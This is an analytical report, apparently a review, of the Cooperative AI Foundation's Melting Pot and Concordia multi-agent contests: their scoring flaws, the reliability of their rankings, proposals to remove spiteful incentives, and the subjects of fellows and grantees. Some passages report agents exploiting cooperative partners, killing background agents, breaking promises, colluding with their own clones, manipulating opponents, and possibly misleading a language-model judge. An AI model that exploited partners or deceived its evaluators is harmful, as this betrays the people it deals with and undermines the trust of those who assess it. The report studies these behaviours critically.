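The organisers also reduced the computing power needed to compete by shrinking the images that agents see from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11. This sped up training without a significant loss of performance. For a contest meant to attract new people, the change was probably at least as useful as the computing credits, because it helped every team.

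*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes three phases. The last column shows how many teams beat the best of the organisers' baseline agents, which set the scale for the scores.

| Phase | Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Teams | Above best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden | 80 for most entries | 23 | 8 |

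The organisers drew 12 practice scenarios from the 51 in the final. Teams could not see the practice scenarios, but for ten days they received scores on them and could adjust their agents in response. About a quarter of the final test was therefore not entirely new to the teams. Each team then chose up to three of its entries for the final, and its best score counted.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) counts 672 submissions from 117 teams, while Trivedi and colleagues count more than 600 participants in over 100 teams, 73 of which submitted agents. CAIF's figures may refer to people and teams that signed up. Only 23 teams reached the final, about a fifth of the 117. That is a respectable number for a difficult task that took months, and it is a much better measure of serious interest than the larger figures.

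### What a score above 1 means

To put every game on the same scale, the organisers set the worst baseline agent's score in each scenario to 0 and the best's to 1. If the worst earned 10 points and the best earned 50, an entry that earned 60 would score 1.25. The organisers averaged the scores within each game, then across the four games.

Eight teams scored above 1, which Trivedi and colleagues present as progress on cooperation. However, a score of 1 is weak evidence of skill in a scenario where the baseline did poorly. Some baselines had trained directly on a test scenario, which should make them hard to beat, but in one of the public *Clean Up* scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues found that an agent trained this way did no better than one that moved at random.

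Averaging scores across games also let a team win without doing well in every one. The top two teams did extremely well in a few games and very badly in others. The organisers later concluded that they should have ranked the teams on each game separately.

### The winners wrote rules

Marlshmallows won first place without using machine learning. The team wrote a separate set of rules for each game and kept adjusting them after watching the results. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the team's agents in *Clean Up* first walked to the west wall and lined up. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others went to eat apples. The cleaners switched to eating when they saw no dirt for a while, or saw enough other players in the water.

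In *Territory: Rooms*, the team's agents began by turning and firing a colouring beam in a fixed sequence. Any neighbour that did not do the same had to be a background agent. They then took walls from background agents and attacked them when they could. In the prisoner's dilemma game, the team's agents preferred to collect the red resource, which stands for defection.

Other leading teams had similar ideas. The team rookie wanted its agents to turn blue in *Allelopathic Harvest* so that they could recognise each other, but it mixed up red and blue in its display and did not notice until the last day. MeltingTeam thought its agents should ideally cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else in the prisoner's dilemma game. It could not get them to tell the two groups apart, so it trained them to cooperate with everyone. Tess-v1 rewarded its agents during training for killing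 other players in *Territory: Rooms*.

These teams were responding sensibly to the rules, because only their own agents' rewards counted. CAIF had defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the score measured only how well the focal agents achieved their goals.

A ranking that ignores how the other players fare can reward teams for harming them. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off, and that the problem was worse with hand-written rules than with trained agents. In one example, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared its territory.

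The organisers could have used a better measure, since Agapiou and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that researchers could also track the background agents' rewards. Agapiou and colleagues did not use the total reward of all players as the main measure for Melting Pot because some of its games are zero-sum, so the total is always zero. That objection did not apply to the contest, which included only scenarios in which agents could pursue their goals and raise total welfare. The organisers later explained that they had expected trained agents not to exploit the difference between the two groups, and had not planned for hand-written agents. They recommended using several measures of welfare in future.

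### Did the best entries cooperate?

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025) looked more closely at which abilities the entries had. All five authors had also worked on the organisers' report, so the study was not an outside review, but its conclusions are critical of the contest.

The study covers 26 entries in the 51 final scenarios. The organisers had marked each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and following a convention. Several demands always appeared together. For example, every scenario marked for teaching was also marked for sanctioning, so nobody could separate the two abilities. Removing these duplicates left 13 demands. Because a demand should make a scenario harder, Tešić and colleagues then dropped six that were associated with higher scores, leaving seven.

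For each entry, their model estimates a "base chance" and an ability for each of the seven demands, all between 0 and 1. To predict the entry's score in a scenario, it multiplies seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario has that demand, and the base chance if it doesn't.

Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and abilities of 0.8 for reciprocity and 0.6 for forgiveness. In a scenario that requires none of the seven abilities, its predicted score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. In a scenario that requires only reciprocity and forgiveness, it is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.37. The researchers work backwards from the real scores to find which abilities would best explain them. Because the model multiplies the numbers, a strength in one ability cannot fully make up for a weakness in another.

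For most entries, the model predicted scores better than the entry's average did, but it predicted poorly for several. The researchers reported ability profiles only for entries where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

Even this was a fairly easy test. The researchers split each entry's results into 816 blocks, or 204 for the weaker entries, trained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Most entries had 16 blocks per scenario, and the 163 test blocks don't divide into whole scenarios, so at least some of the test involved new runs of scenarios the model had already seen. Predicting how an agent would do in an unfamiliar scenario would be harder and more useful.

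High scorers were not consistently more prosocial. They were stronger than low scorers in some abilities, but several low scorers were better than some high scorers at following conventions and at reciprocity. Entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. The high scorers' clearest advantage was a higher base chance, meaning they did especially well in scenarios that required none of these abilities.

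Tešić and colleagues think that leading teams, including some that trained their agents, may have specialised in situations where cooperation brought no advantage. This is plausible and fits what the organisers saw in the videos. But the model does not account for which game an entry was playing, so a team's base chance would also rise if it was very good at one game with few of the seven demands. The top two teams' uneven results make this a real possibility.

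The profiles are also based on the focal agents' own rewards, so a high score labelled "prosocial" doesn't necessarily show that the agents cooperated. In one *Clean Up* scenario, a background agent cleans the river if it sees a focal agent cleaning. Some teams' agents started cleaning, waited for the background agent to join in, and then left to eat apples. They could score well in a scenario meant to test reciprocity by taking advantage of a player that reciprocates. Studying the background agents' rewards would test more directly whether the entries cooperated.

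### What the contest left behind

CAIF's planned report on the contest appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024. Nine contestants co-wrote it, so they gained a publication at a leading conference as well as a chance at a prize.

Other researchers can reuse much of the work. The organisers published their baseline code, and Marlshmallows published its rules. Tešić and colleagues put their data and analysis online, so anyone who doubts their choice of demands can try a different one. The organisers also promised to release the 51 hidden scenarios, which would be useful for research. Teams could then tune their agents to those scenarios, so a future contest would need new ones.

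It is harder to tell whether the contest brought people into the field. Trivedi and colleagues describe a mix of independent researchers, company staff and academics, some of them new to the area, but don't give a breakdown or report how many entrants kept working on cooperation or entered the next contest. It would have taken little work to list the people in the 23 final teams and what they were working on a year later.

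### After the move to language models

The agents have little use outside the contest. A set of rules or a trained agent for *Clean Up* cannot play *Territory: Rooms* or negotiate a contract. Melting Pot also left out language, which many of today's agents use to deal with each other and with people. Most work on Melting Pot would fall under the limits on simple games in the 2026 joint grant call.

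The training method is still relevant because developers also use trial and reward to train language models. An agent trained only to increase its own reward can learn to exploit strangers, and a language model trained that way might too, though the contest cannot show how often this would happen.

Small agents also take much less computing power to test. Most final entries played each of 51 scenarios 80 times, or 4,080 games, while eight weaker ones played each scenario 20 times. Each agent needed only one processor core and 3 gigabytes of memory. A single game of *Allelopathic Harvest* has 2,000 steps and 16 players, which means up to 32,000 decisions. Using a large language model for every decision would be slow and expensive. Researchers can therefore use small agents to find faults in a scoring rule before paying to test larger ones. Some researchers still work in this tradition, including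 Claude Formanek, whose set of tests, Molten Pot, evidently takes its name from Melting Pot.

Many of the same organisers ran a second contest in 2024, this time with language-model agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, CAIF's main aim was to build a community of researchers working on cooperation between language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes how the new contest kept Melting Pot's central idea of testing agents with a range of partners, but applied it to situations such as negotiation, where agents have to persuade each other in words.

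## The Concordia Contest of 2024 and the problem of ranking cooperative agents

The 2024 contest ran on Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for simulations in which language-model agents interact in ordinary English. Its design comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons, in which players say what their characters try to do, and a game master describes the world and decides what happens. In Concordia, language models act as both the players and the game master.

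### Agents and a game master

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, explain how the agents and the game master interact. An agent receives an observation and replies with what it intends to do, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master determines whether the attempt succeeds, writes a short statement of what happened, and sends each agent the part it could have noticed. If two agents attempt incompatible actions, the game master resolves the conflict.

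The game master also tracks facts that matter to the experiment, such as how much money each agent has. If an agent with three coins offers five, the game master can block the payment. Ordinary code can handle this bookkeeping, while the language model handles situations that no written rule covers. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* that designers can leave the model unconstrained or keep it close to fixed rules.

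The main difficulty on the agent's side is memory, because a full record of an agent's life would be too long for the model to read at every step. Concordia therefore stores the record separately and looks up what seems relevant. A typical agent then asks the model what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the agent is, and what such a person would do. Entrants in the contest wrote only the code that selects the memories and asks these questions, which programmers call "scaffolding". The organisers supplied the language model.

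### One turn of haggling

In the haggling game, two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over fruit for several rounds. One of the contest's records shows an entry playing a merchant called Maeve, who is trying to sell bruised apples to another merchant, Linnea. A turn in their negotiation goes roughly like this:

1. The game master tells Maeve that Linnea has offered one coin per apple.
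2. Maeve's scaffolding looks up relevant memories, such as earlier offers, and puts its questions to the model.
3. The model writes Maeve's answer: one coin is a bit low for apples of this quality, but one and a quarter would be fair.
4. The game master records the counteroffer and passes it on to Linnea, whose own program replies.
5. Once the two agree or run out of rounds, the game master updates their coins and apples, and the software works out their scores.

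Suppose the apples cost Maeve one coin each and Linnea can resell them for two. Both gain at any price in between, and neither gains if they fail to agree. At one and a quarter, Maeve gains a quarter of a coin per apple and Linnea gains three quarters. They both want a deal, but each wants a different price, which makes this a mixed-motive setting.

### The five games

The organisers reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, by Chandler Smith of CAIF and colleagues, which appeared at NeurIPS in December 2025. The contest had five games:

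| Game | Situation | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Everyone wants company, but they prefer different pubs |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over fruit | Both sides gain from a deal but want different prices |
| State formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Both villages need defence, but each elder also has to satisfy people at home |
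| Labour collective action | Workers choose between striking and working | A large enough strike raises everyone's pay, but those who keep working earn wages meanwhile |
| Reality show | Contestants talk and then play a short game | Depends on the short game |

The reality show uses the prisoner's dilemma and two other classic games. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. In Stag Hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone.

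The organisers designed most of the scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding and using opportunities for mutual gain. They could then treat an agent's own returns as a measure of how well it cooperated, without deciding how to add up the welfare of different players. This measure works only if the scenarios function as intended, and in the 2023 contest high scorers often left other players badly off. A few of the 2024 test scenarios included uncooperative players to check whether agents could avoid being exploited.

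### Rules, prizes and changing software

A two-day hackathon in early September let people try the software before the contest. CAIF ran the hackathon with Apart Research and offered $2,000 in prizes, according to *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), a notice from CBMM, a research centre at MIT.

The development phase lasted from 15 September to 15 November, two weeks longer than planned. Teams could submit an agent once every 24 hours and get a score on the public scenarios. Final entries were due on 19 November. The organisers then tested them on 14 new scenarios, which used the same five games but varied the time, the place, the number of players and the other agents.

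As in Melting Pot, copies of the entry made up the majority of agents in some scenarios, which is close to self-play, and the minority in others. The five best entries then advanced to a cross-play final, where they played with one another and a baseline agent.

Every entry ran on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024. The organisers also limited how often an agent could call the model at each step. These rules stopped wealthier teams from buying an advantage and kept the cost of testing down.

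The Cooperative AI Foundation offered $10,000 in prizes, $10,000 in travel grants and up to $50,000 in computing credits. Contestants received $33,000 in computing support. This was apparently not enough, since 14 of the 20 teams that answered a post-contest survey felt limited by their computing resources.

The software also kept changing while teams were building their agents, as the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025) show. On 8 October, the developers changed a memory component and warned that this might alter the behaviour of many agents. On 19 October, more than a month into the contest, they added the state formation game. On 13 November, two days before the development phase ended, they fixed a bug that had prevented some players from seeing the outcomes of certain steps.

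These conditions probably favoured experienced programmers. In the survey, teams that rated themselves highly at working with open-source code finished much higher, with a correlation of −0.95 between skill and final rank (negative because first place has the lowest number). The correlation for game theory was +0.20, so teams that rated their knowledge of it highly did slightly worse, if anything. The survey was small and relied on self-assessment, but the contest seems to have tested software engineering more than game theory.

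### How the organisers scored the agents

After each run, a language model turned the outcome into points. The possible range differed between scenarios, so the organisers converted the points to a common scale:

score = (points earned − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

If a scenario's possible points range from −10 to 30, for example, an agent that earns 10 scores 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. The average agent scored 0.426 across the test scenarios. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario and below 0.5 in most.

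CAIF had announced it would rank entries by their average returns, but the organisers mainly used Elo ratings, a system from chess. An agent's rating rises when it beats another agent and falls when it loses, and beating a highly rated agent raises it more. Entries did not play each other in the first round, so a win there evidently meant scoring higher than another entry in the same scenario.

On the usual Elo scale, an agent rated D points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

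1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

After the first round, the leader had a rating of 1588 and the best baseline had 1477. That 111-point gap means the leader should beat the baseline in about 65% of comparisons.

### Fifteen entries above the baseline, or five

Twenty-five teams entered the final evaluation of the Concordia Contest. The Cooperative AI Foundation ran their entries alongside baseline agents, and 15 of the 25 (60%) did better than the best baseline, according to its post on the results. The foundation's 2024 accounts list the 15 alongside totals of 197 participants and 878 submissions, which could suggest a success rate below 2%, but most of those submissions were attempts during development.

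The Elo table matches this figure. The best baseline, a ready-made agent called "rational agent", came 16th out of 26, but the entry just above it led by only three points, which corresponds to winning 50.4% of comparisons. Under other ranking methods, between 13 and 16 entries finished above the baseline.

Smith and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios. In this analysis, only five entries did significantly better than the rational agent, and most of the others did about as well or significantly worse. The trustees' figure is correct as a count of places in the ranking, but it overstates how many teams clearly improved on what the organisers had given them.

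The baseline may also have become harder to beat. On 25 November, six days after the deadline for final entries, the developers released a new version of Concordia that improved several baseline agents and added alternative versions of the rational agent. The published results use that version. If the rational agent in the final was one of the improved ones, teams had practised against a weaker opponent.

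### How the leading agents worked

All three prizewinners competed alone: Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University; Avinaash Anand K, an independent researcher; and Hyeonggeun Yun of Companoid Labs and Herbert Computer. The six agents in the final, including their three, used quite different methods.

| Agent | First round | Final | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4th | 1st | Looks for common ground between the other agents while considering its own expected profit |
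| fluffyagent_v16 | 2nd | 2nd | Builds a description of the situation and the other agents, then prompts the model to reason about it as a trusted adviser |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5th | 3rd | Gives each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and minimises the expected loss |
| super_agent | 3rd | 4th | Considers the other agents' states of mind and follows a cautious strategy |
| Rational agent | 16th | 5th | Baseline supplied by the organisers |
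| MegaMind | 1st | 6th | Switches between several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents |

MegaMind won the first round, where it faced agents that the organisers had written, but its Elo rating fell below the baseline's in the final, where it faced other entries. It came fourth and the baseline came last under three other methods of ranking the final, so its result was not quite as bad as the Elo rating suggests. MegaMind may have done worse in the final because it had learned to recognise the organisers' types of player, which were simpler than the other finalists.

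At least two teams built agents that tried to recognise copies of themselves, a method that had worked well in the 2023 contest. Sherlock, which looked for possible colluders and changed its strategy if it found them, came 23rd. Secret AIgent, which tried to detect clones so that it could cooperate with them, came 20th. The method wasn't enough to win a contest played in natural language, but these results don't prove that it failed, since both agents may have had other weaknesses.

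### Persuasion and enforcing norms

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each game with the abilities they thought it required. Smith and colleagues later compared scores in games with and without each label. Agents did worse where they had to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate, or discourage antisocial behaviour. Each of these demands lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

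The organisers also estimated an ability profile for each agent, using the same kind of model as in the follow-up study of Melting Pot. The best entries differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion. The lowest scorers were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, for example at getting a fellow worker to stop undermining a strike. According to the paper's abstract, agents struggled most with persuasion and norm enforcement.

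The evidence for this is suggestive, but the labels make it hard to be sure. There were eight labels and only five games, and persuasion applied to every game except haggling. Low scores for persuasion could just mean that haggling was easier than the other four games, perhaps because an agent mostly had to agree on a number. Coordination applied only to the pub game, so its effect is hard to separate from whatever else made that game difficult.

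NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest* advertised a test of seven skills, including promise-keeping, reciprocity and partner choice. None of these three is among the eight labels, so the published analysis cannot show how well the agents kept their promises.

Entrants did report the related problem that agents often said one thing and did another, like a worker who promises to join a strike and then goes to work. This may well have been confusion rather than deception, because the organisers also found that agents became distracted and lost track of their goals. These problems were often blamed on the underlying language model.

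### How reliable was the ranking?

Luck considerably influenced the scores. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and a small difference early in a conversation can change the rest of it. The public leaderboard changed so often that several teams aimed for consistent results instead of an occasional high score. The organisers ran each scenario more than once but do not say how many times.

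The choice of ranking method also mattered. In the first round, the eventual winner was fourth by Elo but ranged from second to 13th by the four other methods. Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents came out on top under every method, which is true of the final but not of the first round. The agreement in the final makes it more likely that Cha's agent was the best of the six finalists, though not necessarily of the 25.

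Several participants also reported much higher scores in the development phase than in the final evaluation. The organisers think this may indicate overfitting, where an agent does well in the scenarios its developers practised on but badly in others. The new scenarios therefore tested whether agents could generalise, as intended, but a low score in them may reflect how a team prepared more than what a language-model agent could achieve.

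Every entry used Gemma 2, which made the contest fairer because differences in score came only from scaffolding and luck. But the results don't show whether the same scaffolding would help a stronger model. Detailed step-by-step questions may help a small model that easily loses track of earlier information, but be unnecessary for a larger one.

The judge was also a language model, apparently Gemma 2 again, since rerunning the contest requires no other model. The organisers do not report checking its scores against human judgement. Code handled some tasks, such as tracking goods and calculating payoffs, which left less room for error, but the judge could still misread who had agreed to what in a conversation. An agent might gain by convincing the judge that it had succeeded instead of persuading the other players, although there is no evidence that any entry did this.

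The negotiation over Maeve's apples shows why checking matters. Earlier in the negotiation, Maeve claimed to have paid two coins for each apple, offered to sell them for one and a half, and then lowered the price further. If the claim was true, Maeve was offering to sell at a loss. If it was false, it was an odd bluff, because it made the offer look foolish. A language model's summary for the organisers mentioned neither possibility. It praised Maeve's patience and called the result a "pragmatic agreement".

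The organisers also had a model rate agents on traits such as fairness and empathy, and found that agents with better ratings tended to score more points. This may be because fair agents achieved better results, but the correlation could also arise if the models that rated behaviour and awarded points both gave higher scores to polite, agreeable language.

### What newer models change

Leading models in late 2026 are far more capable than a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024. They lose track of a negotiation much less easily, so many of the failures in the contest are weak evidence about today's agents. But greater ability does not automatically make agents more cooperative.

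The Cooperative AI Foundation's post *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reasoned before answering. It also cites Li and Shirado, who found that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less. One would expect this from the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, since a more capable model is more likely to identify defection as the higher-scoring choice.

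Newer agents also differ from people in how they bargain. *Cooperate to Compete*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a game in which players make private, non-binding deals while racing to complete secret objectives. The average language-model agent accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for humans. The best human players also kept their agreements significantly less often than the best model did.

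In the 2024 contest, it was often unclear whether an agent had failed to cooperate because it was selfish or because it was confused. If researchers repeated the contest with today's stronger models, they could more easily study what an agent does when it understands that it could gain by breaking a deal.

### Concordia 2.0

The developers rebuilt much of the software after the contest and released Concordia 2.0 on 4 July 2025. The game master is now made from interchangeable parts, as the agents are. One part might handle memory, another planning and another the payoffs. Designers can also choose whether players take turns, as in a conversation, or act at the same time, as in a market where everyone submits a bid together.

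This makes it easier to find out why an agent fails. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that a researcher whose agent keeps losing negotiations could replace only its planning component and rerun the test. Version 2.0 can also save a simulation partway through and reload it, so researchers could put several agents into the same moment of a negotiation. This would remove some of the luck that affected the contest.

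The new design makes the contest entries harder to reuse. Teams wrote them for version 1.8, and according to the release notes in Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026), the developers deleted all the outdated files in February 2026. The entries and the old version are still public, but combining the entries with newer features would probably require some rewriting.

Concordia is also used outside AI testing. Researchers at the United Nations University built a web application that lets people set up social simulations without writing code. The university's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced that anyone can download and modify the application.

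### Why a ranking can reward spite

Contests like this can reward agents for accepting a lower return to beat a rival, and better models and software cannot solve that problem. Suppose an agent can choose between an outcome where it and its rival both get 5 points and one where it gets 4 and the rival gets 1. An agent that wants the highest return for itself chooses the first, but one that wants to finish ahead chooses the second, because it gives up one point to gain a lead of three.

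Caspar Oesterheld, who co-wrote the 2020 workshop paper on safe Pareto improvements, discusses this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Organisers could avoid it by paying entrants in proportion to their points, so that an agent with 100 points earns $100 regardless of how the others do. But then people would earn money just for entering, and charging an entry fee to prevent this might bring the contest under gambling law. Much of the reward is also prestige, which organisers cannot hand out in proportion to points because it goes to whoever comes top.

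How much an entrant gains from spite depends on how much it gives up to hurt its opponents and on the number of entrants. Suppose every entrant plays every other entrant once, and all but one always choose 5 each, while the remaining one always chooses 4 for itself and 1 for its opponent.

| Entrants | Spiteful entrant's total | Total for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 |
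| 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 20 | 21 |

The spiteful entrant loses one point in every game, but each of the others loses four points only once, so harming everyone is a losing strategy with six or more entrants. If an agent could give up one point to take 100 from an opponent, however, spite would help it in a contest with as many as 100 entrants. If the agent lost nothing by harming others, spite could help it in a contest of any size.

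An agent can also single out a rival to hurt. If only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, every point one takes from the other helps it win. Oesterheld thinks that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where there are few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself, but expects more opportunities in complex games. Concordia's games allow almost anything an agent can put into words, so they probably offer some of these opportunities.

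The first round of the contest avoided this problem. Entries played only with agents that the organisers had written, so hurting another player did not improve an entry's place in the ranking. The 2023 contest worked in the same way. Its fault was that teams had no reason to care what happened to the other players, though they also had no reason to harm them for its own sake.

The cross-play final was more vulnerable to sabotage. Six agents played with the same agents they were ranked against, and Elo ratings depend on who scores higher, so lowering a rival's score could help an agent as much as raising its own. No published result shows that any finalist did this. But one entrant, whose peace_agent tried to manipulate its opponents' reasoning, described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment", even though the organisers had built the games around mutual gain.

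This kind of spite is only a means of winning. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, discusses a worse kind, in which an AI system wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. The two could look identical in a single game, so a contest that rewards spite could draw attention to agents that would be dangerous to copy, even if their developers only wanted to win.

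### Splitting the entrants into two groups

Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the entrants at random into Group A and Group B. Agents from Group A play only against agents from Group B, but the organisers rank each group separately, so no agent plays against one it is competing with for a place. In the example above, an agent that chose 4 and 1 would now score one point less and hurt only an opponent in the other ranking, so 5 each is better.

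Academic conferences face a similar problem when authors review one another's papers. A reviewer may be tempted to mark down a paper that competes with their own, and organisers can prevent this by assigning reviewers only papers that don't compete with theirs.

Splitting the entrants makes the results less precise. With 40 entrants in two equal groups, each agent meets 20 opponents instead of 39. (Oesterheld gives 19, which seems to be a slip.) If opponents vary at random, the uncertainty in an agent's average score rises by about 40%. This matters most in small contests, where spite is also most tempting. A final with six agents would have only three in each group.

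Games with more than two players need a further change. If one agent from Group A joined three from Group B, the three would still be playing with rivals from their own group. The organisers could count only the Group A agent's score and run separate games to score each member of Group B. That should work, but it would take many more runs, and the organisers had already chosen a small language model because of the expense.

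Other people can also bring back the incentive for spite by producing an unofficial ranking that entrants care about. If the organisers publish the agents, anyone can run them all against each other and announce an overall winner. Even without the agents, people may compare the top scores from the two groups. Oesterheld suggests publishing less, for example only each agent's distance from the top score in its group. But if the same simple agent appears in both groups, an observer can use it to work out how the two sets of scores compare. Publishing only the order would hide more, but readers could no longer tell whether second place was close to first or far behind.

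Keeping the agents secret would also conflict with the purpose of these contests. CAIF wanted to find out which designs lead to more cooperation, and the Concordia organisers released the agents' code so that others could check and build on the results. For a research funder, accepting some risk of an unofficial ranking is probably better than withholding the agents.

The split leaves two other incentives in place. Prizes for only the top few can still encourage gambling. A developer may prefer an agent with a 10% chance of coming first and a 90% chance of coming last to one that reliably finishes in the middle, even if the reliable agent earns far more on average. Agents can also still gain by exploiting their partners, as in the 2023 contest. If an agent can choose between 5 each and 6 for itself with nothing for its partner, it will place higher in its group by taking the 6.

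## Whether researchers came from other disciplines

The two contests tested people who could already program AI agents, but the 2020 agenda also needed researchers from other disciplines. CAIF has since offered about 200 summer school places, chosen 30 PhD fellows and listed 17 grants. These totals don't show how many people came from another discipline.

### What a larger headcount can mean

A field can grow because people change subject, because people already in it get the support to stay or do more, or because people rename existing work. Publication records should help distinguish these causes. An economist who changed subject would have papers on AI agents only after coming into contact with the field. A researcher who gained support would keep working on the same questions but publish more, hire someone, or stay in the area longer than similar people without support. If the work was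 only renamed, the questions, methods, co-authors and pace would stay the same.

Wolfram Barfuss was working on collective cooperative intelligence before the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) funded a project on it, so he did not change subject because of CAIF. According to CAIF, he gave a seminar called "Collective Cooperative Intelligence" in May 2022. The following year, CAIF awarded €172,000 for a project at the University of Bonn called "Conceptualizing Collective Cooperative Intelligence". The money may have made the research faster or better.

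Christian Schroeder de Witt is a stronger example of what support can do. CAIF's 2021 grant to Jakob Foerster's group at Oxford paid for Schroeder de Witt's postdoc, and by 2025 Schroeder de Witt was supervising two of CAIF's PhD fellows and teaching at its summer school. A supervisor can bring students into a field for decades, so this may turn out to be one of the best uses of CAIF's money. But the grant helped a machine learning researcher join a machine learning group, so it didn't bring in a researcher from another discipline.

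### The subjects of the 30 PhD fellows

The Cooperative AI Foundation published a short biography of each fellow in the first and second cohorts. The table uses the fellow's department or degree subject where the biography gives one, and otherwise the research the biography describes.

| Current subject | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, machine learning or AI | 16 | 11 | 27 |
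| Statistics | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cognitive science | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Information studies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Economics | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Game theory is much better represented than the table suggests. Six fellows list it among their current interests, and two more work on social choice or on the overlap between economics and computing. However, nearly all of them study it as a branch of computer science, usually called algorithmic game theory, which covers questions such as how hard it is to compute a stable outcome. This part of game theory was already the closest to AI.

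A few fellows did change subject at some point. Julia Karbing studied economics and philosophy before starting a PhD in machine learning at Oxford. Daphne Cornelisse has a first degree in neuroscience and a master's in AI. Jennifer Za Nzambi has a background in both computer science and economics. Karbing and Cornelisse had already switched when CAIF chose them, so the fellowship cannot have caused the change.

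Several others had already worked on cooperation. Hannah Erlebach, for example, had helped develop both Welfare Diplomacy, a test of cooperation between language models, and a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates. CAIF asks for a clear commitment to multi-agent problems, which is easiest to show by having worked on them. An economist with a good idea but no record in AI would find that commitment harder to show.

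Researchers can still borrow ideas from other disciplines while staying in their own. Annie Ulichney, the statistician in the second cohort, draws on economics to study how AI can support decisions when people respond to incentives. Dhara Yu, the cognitive scientist, studies how people and machines use social norms to solve coordination problems. But a computer scientist who reads economics will probably choose different questions from an economist who takes up AI, and the 2020 agenda depended on conversations between such people.

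### Lecturers and grant holders

The summer school's lecturers came from a slightly wider range of disciplines. Eight people from outside CAIF's staff lectured in 2025, and all but Audrey Tang and Nora Ammann worked in computing. CAIF described talks by six guests at the 2026 school, five of whom worked in computing. The sixth, Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University, spoke about how legal principles could guide AI systems and whether powerful systems would obey the law. No lecturer in either year came from an economics department.

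Grants reach further. The Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 up to December 2024, and the Cooperative AI Foundation added five in July 2025. Researchers in computing or AI lead 12 of the 17. The others are:

- Barfuss's project in Bonn, which studies large groups of learning agents as a complex system.
- A Stanford project on how people judge helping and hindering, led jointly by a psychologist, Tobias Gerstenberg, and a computer scientist, Dorsa Sadigh.
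- A project at the University of Washington on how norms emerge, led by Max Kleiman-Weiner, whose training is in cognitive science.
- Sophia Hatz's project on coercion, from a department of peace and conflict research.
- A study of risks to international security by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

These five received about 29% of the roughly $3.7 million CAIF awarded across the 17 grants. Nearly half of their share went to the jointly led Stanford project, and the two peace and security grants made up less than 3% of the total.

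Even Hatz was not new to AI, having already led a working group on international AI governance at Uppsala. The grant may have moved Hatz from studying how governments manage AI to the technical question of how to measure an AI system's ability to coerce. That would be a real change of the kind the 2020 agenda was meant to encourage.

Career risk plausibly explains the difference between grants and fellowships. An established psychologist can add a project on AI without risking a career, and can find a computer scientist to work with. A doctoral student in economics has to satisfy examiners and future employers in economics, who may not value a thesis on language-model agents. A larger research budget would not remove that risk, but a joint supervisor or a promised postdoctoral post might.

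The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Events* mentioned sociology and economics in its description of the 2025 summer school. Afterwards, the foundation wrote that the field needed more computer scientists with a grounding in game theory, but also researchers from complex systems and the social sciences, and that it tried to select for this mix. It did not publish the participants' subjects, though it could probably do so easily for 2024, since it asked student applicants for their degree subject on that year's form.

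The limited public evidence suggests that the range of disciplines narrows in the more advanced programmes. The online course has attracted an economics student and a journalist, but 27 of the 30 PhD fellows are in computing. If the summer schools had many social scientists and the fellowship had none, CAIF would know that it was losing them between those two stages.

### The same people in several programmes

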